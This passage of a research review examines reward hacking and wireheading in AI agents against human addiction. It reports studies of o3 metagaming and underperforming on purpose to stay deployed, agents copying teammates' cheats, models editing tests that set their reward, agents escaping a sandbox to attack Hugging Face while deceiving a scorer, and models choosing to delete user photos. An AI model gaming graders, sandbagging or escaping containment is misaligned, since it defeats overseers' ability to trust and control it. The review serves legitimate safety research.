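OpenAI couldn't yet tell whether the apparent improvement in the first row came from the model learning to behave well for good reasons or learning to stop writing down its thoughts about being graded. On a coding task that was impossible to complete, metagaming hardly changed, from 62.1% to 58.3%. A model can get through safety training by adjusting its guess about what that training rewards, which may take less change than adopting the values its developers intended.

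Whether an agent cheats can also depend on whether it has seen others cheat. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. The agents could see a shared record of their teammates' submissions. Most agents that rarely cheated when working alone did so after seeing a teammate cheat, and 94% did so after seeing a cheat that the system had accepted. Most copied the cheat even when it was labelled as rejected. On a new problem with an empty record, 70% of the agents that had previously seen an accepted cheat cheated, compared with 32% of those that had seen nothing.

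An agent that sees a cheat accepted learns what the grader allows, so a reward-seeker should then cheat more. An agent that simply imitates its teammates should too, and the willingness to copy rejected cheats fits imitation better. Under either explanation, a lone agent may cheat rarely without having a settled preference for honest work.

### Whether abler systems are less coherent

All of this assumes that a model has a stable aim that tests might uncover, which the AI researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein doubted in a 2023 essay, *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment*. He conjectured that more intelligent systems are less coherent, meaning that their behaviour is harder to explain as the pursuit of one consistent goal. In a small informal survey, he asked some colleagues to rank AI models, animals, people and organisations by intelligence, and others to rank them by coherence. Those ranked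 as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent. If he is right, AI systems will resemble the single-minded reward-maximiser of the theoretical arguments less as they become more capable.

The survey measured impressions, and people may see more inconsistency in a human being than in an ant because a human being does so many more things. In *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026), Alexander Hägele, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues tested the idea on language models. They had models attempt the same tasks repeatedly and split the errors into two parts. Bias is error in a consistent direction, as when a model makes the same mistake every time. Variance is error that changes from one attempt to the next. Their measure of incoherence is the share of the total that comes from variance:

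$$\text{incoherence}=\frac{\text{variance}}{\text{bias}^2+\text{variance}}.$$

The models' errors became more incoherent the longer the models reasoned and acted. Larger models tended to be more coherent than smaller ones on easy tasks, but on hard tasks they were often no more coherent, and sometimes less.

That supports part of the conjecture, but variance can make up a larger share of a model's error even as the model becomes less erratic. Suppose a small model has a squared bias of 50 and a variance of 50, and so an incoherence of 50%. If a larger model has a squared bias of 5 and a variance of 15, its incoherence is 75%, even though both are much lower. Systematic cheating is a form of bias, so a model could be incoherent in most of its failures and still exploit a certain kind of grader every time.

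The o3 results count against the conjecture. An action that an agent takes with probability $p$ has a variance of $p(1-p)$, which is greatest when $p$ is one half. For promise-breaking, the early checkpoint's variances were 0.24 and 0.18 under the two beliefs about the grader, and the late checkpoint's were 0.11 and 0.08. Further training therefore made the model more consistent for a given belief. But this was a single forced-choice task, and Hägele and colleagues found the most incoherence in long, difficult work. A more capable agent might reliably choose to please its grader and still become incoherent during the months of careful planning that Cohen's far-sighted agent would need to secure its reward.

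### Wireheading, and the motives behind it

Very little of this behaviour is wireheading. The late o3 checkpoint broke its promise in order to finish a task, and it didn't tamper with the grader. Gray Swan's tests don't use the score to train the model, so there is no reward signal to capture. Redwood's test-editing models came closest, because they changed files that determined their reward during training, which counts as wireheading by Armstrong's definition. But the training set-up let the models edit those files and rewarded the result, so a learned habit of editing tests would explain what they did. Nothing shows that they wanted a higher reward for its own sake.

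In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were taking a cybersecurity test broke out of their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Faisal reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages while looking for ways to deceive the automatic scorer. The agents were trying to corrupt a measurement, but that measurement was an evaluation result, and the attack alone doesn't show whether they valued a high score or had learned from training to finish tasks by any available route.

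Højmark and colleagues distinguish a model that treats its grader's approval as an end in itself from one that seeks approval as a means to something else, such as avoiding modification or gaining influence. *Why do models task game* raises two duller possibilities: the model may be following a crude rule of thumb, or may have misunderstood what the user wanted. Most of these motives can look alike in training, but they come apart when the grader loses its power:

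| Why the model satisfies its grader | What it should do once the grader can no longer affect it |
|---|---|
| It values approval in itself | Keep seeking approval, or take control of whatever grants it |
| Approval protects another goal | Stop trying to please the grader and pursue the other goal |
| It is following a habit | Carry on as before |

Only the first motive leads directly to wireheading. A model with the second motive might still seize its reward signal to avoid being changed by training, as Quintin Pope expected Turner's robot to do.

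Researchers can't easily run the test that the table describes, because the model has to believe that the grader is powerless, and models are increasingly good at spotting staged situations. They also can't simply read the motive in the chain of thought. Even o3's full reasoning often left it unclear why the model misbehaved. OpenAI found that o3 used "reward", "grade" and "score" more or less interchangeably, switched between talking about training and evaluation, and referred to unseen "watchers" and a "scoreboard".

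In one test, OpenAI told the model that scoring above a certain threshold on a set of questions would prevent its deployment. The released version of o3 sometimes answered badly on purpose (the 10.8% in the earlier table), whereas a model trying only to maximize its score on those questions would have answered as well as it could. OpenAI concluded that the consequences for deployment were at least part of the reason. When it reversed the rule, so that a low score would block deployment, the model's awareness of being tested no longer increased over the course of training. At least in those samples, o3 gave up a high score for something else, though it may have done so on the assumption that some hidden grader preferred it to stay in use.

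## How far the comparison with humans holds

No experiment on today's models shows what a much more capable agent would do if it understood its reward signal and could reach it. People are the most capable learners anyone can observe, so writers on both sides appeal to them. The hopeful argument runs as follows:

1. People learn from reward.
2. They understand their reward system well enough to know that drugs or electrodes would stimulate it.
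3. Most of them don't devote their lives to stimulating it.
4. Trained AI agents resemble people in whatever explains this restraint.
5. Most trained agents therefore won't devote themselves to capturing their reward.

The conclusion depends on the fourth premise, which is easy to leave unstated. If people avoid heroin only because it ruins their health, we can't use their restraint to predict whether an agent with no health to lose would wirehead.

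Addiction supports the opposite argument, that wireheading should be more common among artificial agents than among people. Drugs act directly on the human reward system, and some users become addicted, including well-informed ones such as anaesthetists. An artificial agent might reach its reward more easily and have fewer reasons to hold back. Everitt and colleagues note that people can see how drugs and similar exploits produce reward, and find no principled reason why an advanced system designed to maximise reward couldn't use such exploits too. Kiefer (2025) goes further in *On the possibility of deep alignment*, arguing that addiction is a disorder in people but that a pure reinforcement learning agent has "no possible grounds for diverging from this course of action". He expects the tendency to wirehead to grow as the agent understands itself and the world better.

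Both versions concern agents designed to pursue reward. The human example might help settle whether training produces such agents, so the mirror argument can't rest on the assumption that it does.

### Whether people are reinforcement learners

In 2022, Turner and Pope made the case for studying people. Something in the way people learn leads many of them to care about their children, their dogs and strangers, not only about their own reward. Nobody knows exactly how this happens, but since it does, researchers could find out. In the discussion that followed, a supporter pointed out that the principles of bird flight also work for aircraft that can lift a ton, even though no bird can.

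A critic replied that human values look stable mainly because people have so little power to change themselves or their surroundings. Once people had contraception, for example, many chose to have the pleasure of sex without the children. This resembles wireheading when measured against what evolution selected for, but most people who use contraception don't feel that they have betrayed their values, and many still choose to have children. The example shows that a learner with more control can separate a reward from its original function, which is a loss only if the learner cared about that function.

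Roman Leventov, commenting on Turner's essay about reward, rejected the comparison altogether. He argued that people aren't reinforcement learners at the level of neurons, which don't encode a policy, or at the level of thinking. He prefers active inference, a theory in which people hold beliefs about the world and about what kind of person they are, and act to make those beliefs come true. On this view, someone might turn down cocaine because taking it doesn't fit their picture of themselves.

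In *Where does value come from?*, Juechems and Summerfield raise a narrower doubt. They accept that reinforcement learning explains many habits and plans, and the brain signals that accompany expected rewards. But an artificial agent playing a video game receives its points through a dedicated input, whereas nothing in nature awards points to an animal. The taste of an apple is a sensation like any other, and the animal has to work out its value. They call this the "reward paradox", and it implies that a person has no single score to manipulate, only various parts of the brain that help to value things.

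The hopeful argument can hold even if both objections to its first premise are correct, because it needs only that rewarding experiences strengthen behaviour and that something can trigger this effect directly, as electrodes do in rats and people. The objections weaken the fourth premise more, because they suggest reasons for human restraint that might not apply to a trained network. Leventov himself expected sufficiently intelligent agents trained in rich enough environments to behave as active inference describes, even if their designers used reinforcement learning. If he is right, the comparison with people could hold better as AI systems become more capable.

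The premises about understanding and restraint also need qualifying. People know that drugs feel good, but nobody can inspect and edit their own brain as an AI agent might edit a file. Most people have also never had free access to strong stimulation. Their restraint is evidence about rewards that are expensive, illegal or fairly weak, whereas about half of the Geneva mice became addicted to direct stimulation.

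### What an AI system could capture

The human brain both produces reward signals and makes decisions. A language model's training reward is usually a number in separate software, which uses it to adjust the network. The model often doesn't receive this number, so it may have nothing to feel or enjoy when the number goes up.

Neural networks contain partial counterparts to the brain's reward signals. *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* (2026) identifies "value neurons", whose activity predicts how well the model's current attempt will turn out, and "dopamine neurons", whose activity tracks the prediction error at each step of reasoning. These signals are estimates, so forcing a value neuron to a high reading might make the model overconfident but wouldn't change the score that training uses.

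Models also behave as though some states were better than others. In the Center for AI Safety's *AI Wellbeing*, models tried to end bad experiences when they could. Separate measures of how good or bad an experience was for a model agreed more closely in larger models. The study covered 56 models, according to Fortune (2026). If larger models have more consistent preferences about their own states, they may have more reason to control those states.

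Berg and Kaiser (2026), in *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, tested this with something close to an electrode and a lever. They recorded the internal activity of a model, OLMo-2-32B, as it processed passages about states such as contentment and relief, then subtracted its activity on passages about states such as dread and frustration. Adding the difference to the model's activity makes its writing more cheerful, and subtracting it makes the writing gloomier. They applied one of these adjustments without telling the model what it was. They then gave the model one tool that applied the adjustment and another that removed it, with eight chances to use them.

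| Adjustment | How often the model applied it at the first chance | How often the model removed it when active |
|---|---|---|
| Positive, full strength | 13.5% of conversations | 4–5% of turns |
| Negative, full strength | – | About 35% of turns |
| Random direction | 6.5% of conversations | About 7% of turns |

The model got rid of bad states far more readily than it sought good ones. In a comparison group that had experienced no adjustment, it used the tool in 10% of conversations. With 200 conversations in each group, the gap between 10% and 13.5% is only seven conversations, which could easily be due to chance. Olds's rats, by contrast, pressed the pedal at least eight times as often once it delivered current.

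This is weak evidence about wireheading in general. It comes from one model whose weights stayed fixed, so using the tool couldn't form a habit the way pressing a pedal does in a rat. The model could also have inferred from its own gloomy writing that something needed resetting. Berg and Kaiser also describe related work by Sid Black and Joseph Bloom, in which two Qwen models rarely adjusted themselves during ordinary tasks but sometimes did so after a simulated user repeatedly rejected their work.

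An agent that presses a button while in a bad state isn't necessarily seeking relief. In *The Pain Axis*, Tagliabue, Dung and Berg (2026) steered Qwen 2.5 models by adding a pattern associated with pain to their activity, and offered them buttons with harmful effects, such as deleting a user's photos or the model's own weights. Steered models and models fine-tuned for the experiment chose these buttons in 51% to 94% of trials, compared with 0% to 5% for unsteered models, even when pressing brought no relief. Tagliabue and colleagues concluded that the pattern mainly disrupted the models' avoidance of harm.

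On balance, current language models are less likely than people to wirehead for pleasure because they do not feel reward. That could change if designers built agents that received their reward as an input and kept learning from it.

### Barriers, appetites and costs

People can't reach their reward systems without a drug or a surgeon, but an AI agent's score is data on a computer, and the agent can change it if it can write to the right file. If the score is on a separate, well-secured machine, though, it may be as hard for a present-day model to reach as the brain is for a person. An agent can therefore wirehead more easily than a person only when the security is poor or the agent is skilled enough to get past it. Unlike the skull, that security has to keep working as the agent's skill grows.

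Appetite gives people another kind of limit. Juechems and Summerfield describe animals as trying to keep several needs near a set point, or target level. The reward for an action is the amount by which it brings the animal closer to the target:

$$r=\lVert\theta^*-\theta\rVert-\lVert\theta^*-\theta'\rVert,$$

where $\theta^*$ is the target, $\theta$ is the animal's present state and $\theta'$ is its state afterwards. Suppose an animal is three units short of food and four short of water, which puts it at a distance of 5 from its target. The first unit of water reduces the distance to about 4.24, a reward of 0.76. The fourth brings a reward of only 0.16, and a fifth takes the animal past its target and brings −0.16. At that point it should stop drinking and look for food.

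Designers can give an agent a reward with an upper limit, and Kiefer thinks such goals are more stable than unlimited ones. But satiety offers little protection against wireheading once an agent can reset its own needs, as Metoyer's agents could with a button. Boredom has the same weakness. It may lead an agent to leave a lever and explore, but if boredom is part of how the agent's reward is calculated, an agent that takes control of its reward also removes its boredom.

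Drugs and electrodes can bypass satiety in animals too, as shown by mice that stimulated their own dopamine neurons. So satiety can't explain much of why people avoid hard drugs, and an agent without it may be missing less protection than one might expect.

Having several drives may matter more than having drives that switch off. Byrnes makes this point in *Reward button alignment*, which considers deliberately getting an AI hooked on a button that its owners press when it does good work. He thinks this is a terrible plan, because a capable AI would try to seize the button. Addicts often want to stop wanting their drug, which Byrnes attributes to the many other innate drives that compete with it. To make the button work reliably, designers would have to weaken or remove the AI's other drives, leaving it rather like a depressed person who no longer enjoys music or company. An agent trained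 on a single score might lack other drives from the start, and so have no reason to want to stop wanting the score.

People also avoid drugs because of the damage they do. Hibbard named his health and relationships as the things he cares about now and would lose. Ring and Orseau compare their reward-seeking agent to a drug user, but note that it can still reason and receive information from the world. Their goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents are more like human users, because they have to replace their view of the world with a false one.

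Whether a real agent would stay clear-headed after wireheading depends on how it thinks. Byrnes expects reward signals to guide planning in a brain-like AI, so a signal stuck at its maximum would make every thought seem equally good and planning impossible. But the AI would be thinking normally until then and could use that time to arrange its own protection, so a person in a drug haze is a poor guide to what it would do beforehand.

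Social pressure is also weaker for AI systems. Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues note in *AI alignment is a human problem* that the norms and institutions that constrain people don't constrain these systems. Developers can still shut a model down or retrain it, but that threat gives the model as much reason to hide or delay tampering as to abstain from it.

Human addicts sometimes protect their addiction without planning to. *Drug addicts and deceptively aligned agents* argues that drug cultures cut their members off from the rest of society, which strengthens their attachment to the drug. A clear-headed agent could arrange such protection on purpose. Without bodily harm or social ties, an agent that wants its reward is therefore more likely to be captured, and the capture is harder to reverse.

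### Before access and after deployment

Most people experience years of family, food, friendship and play before anyone offers them a drug. If values learned early tend to persist, this order protects people. An AI system might instead be able to edit its score from the first day of training, and would then have no values learned from earlier rewards to help it decide whether to do so. But designers can prevent the system from editing its score until late in training, which gives them more control over the order than most parents have.

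In an exchange with Byrnes, a commenter argued that people's attachment to real things comes from evolution, not from learning during their lives, so an artificial agent that learned only from its own reward would be drawn to wireheading. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* describes the division behind this argument, between a part of the brain that learns from experience and a mostly hardwired part that determines what is rewarded. Byrnes replied that learning alone can produce such an attachment. An agent may come to value pressing a real button, and later learning about the wire behind it doesn't make the wire attractive. Cutting into the wall to reach the wire would destroy what the agent values. On his account, an agent can resist wireheading without help from evolution, but it has to avoid trying the wire even once, because that could get it hooked.

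Language models have read about graders, reward and cheating before anyone trains them by reward. People also learn about cocaine long before they encounter it, and as Byrnes says, nobody gets addicted by reading about it. But a language model may imitate what it has read about. Reading also affects a model that already wants to please its grader, as when invented documents about what the grader rewards changed how often the late o3 checkpoint broke its promise. Prior reading therefore makes an AI system more likely than a person to think about reward from the start, though it doesn't by itself make the system want to control the reward signal.

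Finally, people keep learning throughout their lives, so a first dose of a drug can change what they want next. Most deployed language models don't update their weights as they work. If one of them edits a score file, nothing reinforces the behaviour, and the next conversation starts with the same model. This greatly lowers the risk that tampering will gradually become a habit after deployment, although a model with a long memory could still learn from its notes, as Gwern's recurrent network learned from its record of past rewards. Tampering learned during training can spread further than one person's addiction, because developers may make millions of copies of the model.

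### A late discovery

Suppose an agent is learning to write software and earns a reward of up to 1 for each task, depending on how well its program does on a set of tests. Near the end of training, when it averages 0.9, an engineer accidentally gives it permission to edit the file that holds its score. Compare it with a 30-year-old who is offered cocaine for the first time.

An adult offered a drug at a party and an AI agent able to edit its own score both begin by judging the option with values they formed without it, and both may know what it would do. The adult can refuse and leave the party, and needs to make that decision only a few times. The agent can't leave, because the training program keeps giving it tasks, and it chooses its actions partly at random. If it has a 1 in 10,000 chance of editing its score on each task, there is about an 86% chance that it will do so at least once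 in its next 20,000 tasks.

What happens next depends on how strongly each success reinforces the behaviour:

| Effect of each success on the chance of tampering | Tasks until tampering becomes routine, on average |
|---|---|
| Raises it by a tenth | About 110,000 |
| Doubles it | About 20,000 |

Training ends long before tampering takes over in the first row, and at about the same time in the second. These figures ignore any effect of honest work on the chance of tampering. The agent's skill helps limit tampering here, because editing the score gains it only 0.1 over its usual reward. If the file accepted a score of 1,000, each successful edit could have a much larger effect. The reward from cocaine is not capped near the reward from a good day's work.

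After first trying a drug, an adult may be discouraged from taking more by a hangover, an anxious partner or a bad day at work. The agent faces none of these, and training strengthens whatever thoughts led it to the file. But once engineers notice the mistake, they can close the file and restore a copy of the agent from before it gained access, which nobody can do for an addict.

The agent might also refuse on purpose, as Turner expects. That works if its refusal is firm enough to last through thousands of partly random choices. Byrnes finds late discovery less reassuring. In his plan, designers introduce the reward button only after the AI understands the world well, and he expects a few presses to be enough to make it plan for more, just as one delicious meal can make someone plan to return to a restaurant. His AI plans with what it has learned, so it could change its behavior much faster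 than the agent in the table. Introducing the button late to such an AI helps only if the AI's existing values can compete with the new reward.

### Which findings carry over

Human and animal findings are most likely to apply to machines when they depend on how learning works, and least likely when they depend on bodies, families or the particular drugs people take.

| Finding in people or animals | Whether it should carry over | A test in machines |
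|---|---|---|
| Knowing about a drug doesn't create a craving for it | Probably, if the agent's values come from rewards it has received | Tell some agents about an editable score, let others edit it a few times, and compare what they do later |
| Rats often give up cocaine for a good alternative | Probably, if the agent has sampled both options | Raise the reward for honest work while keeping the reward for tampering fixed |
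| Most veterans addicted in Vietnam didn't become addicted again at home | Uncertain, because they changed their whole way of life | Remove access to the score, train on other tasks, then restore access |
| Illness and disgrace deter some users | Only if designers provide a substitute | Charge a price for tampering, as Metoyer did |
| About one in five cocaine users becomes dependent | No | None, because each design would have its own rate |
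| Men with higher IQ scores have fewer alcohol disorders | Not as it stands, because jobs and family background may explain part of it | Vary the agent's ability while keeping its goal and its access the same |

Researchers could also run an experiment on timing with machines that would be unethical with people. They could train many copies of the same network on the same tasks and make the score editable for some copies at the start, for others halfway through and for the rest near the end. Every copy would need the same number of further tasks after gaining access, so that the late group had as much time to learn how to tamper. If the late group still tampered less, that would support the idea that values formed before access protect an agent. Researchers could then repeat the experiment with larger networks to find out whether the protection grows or shrinks with ability.
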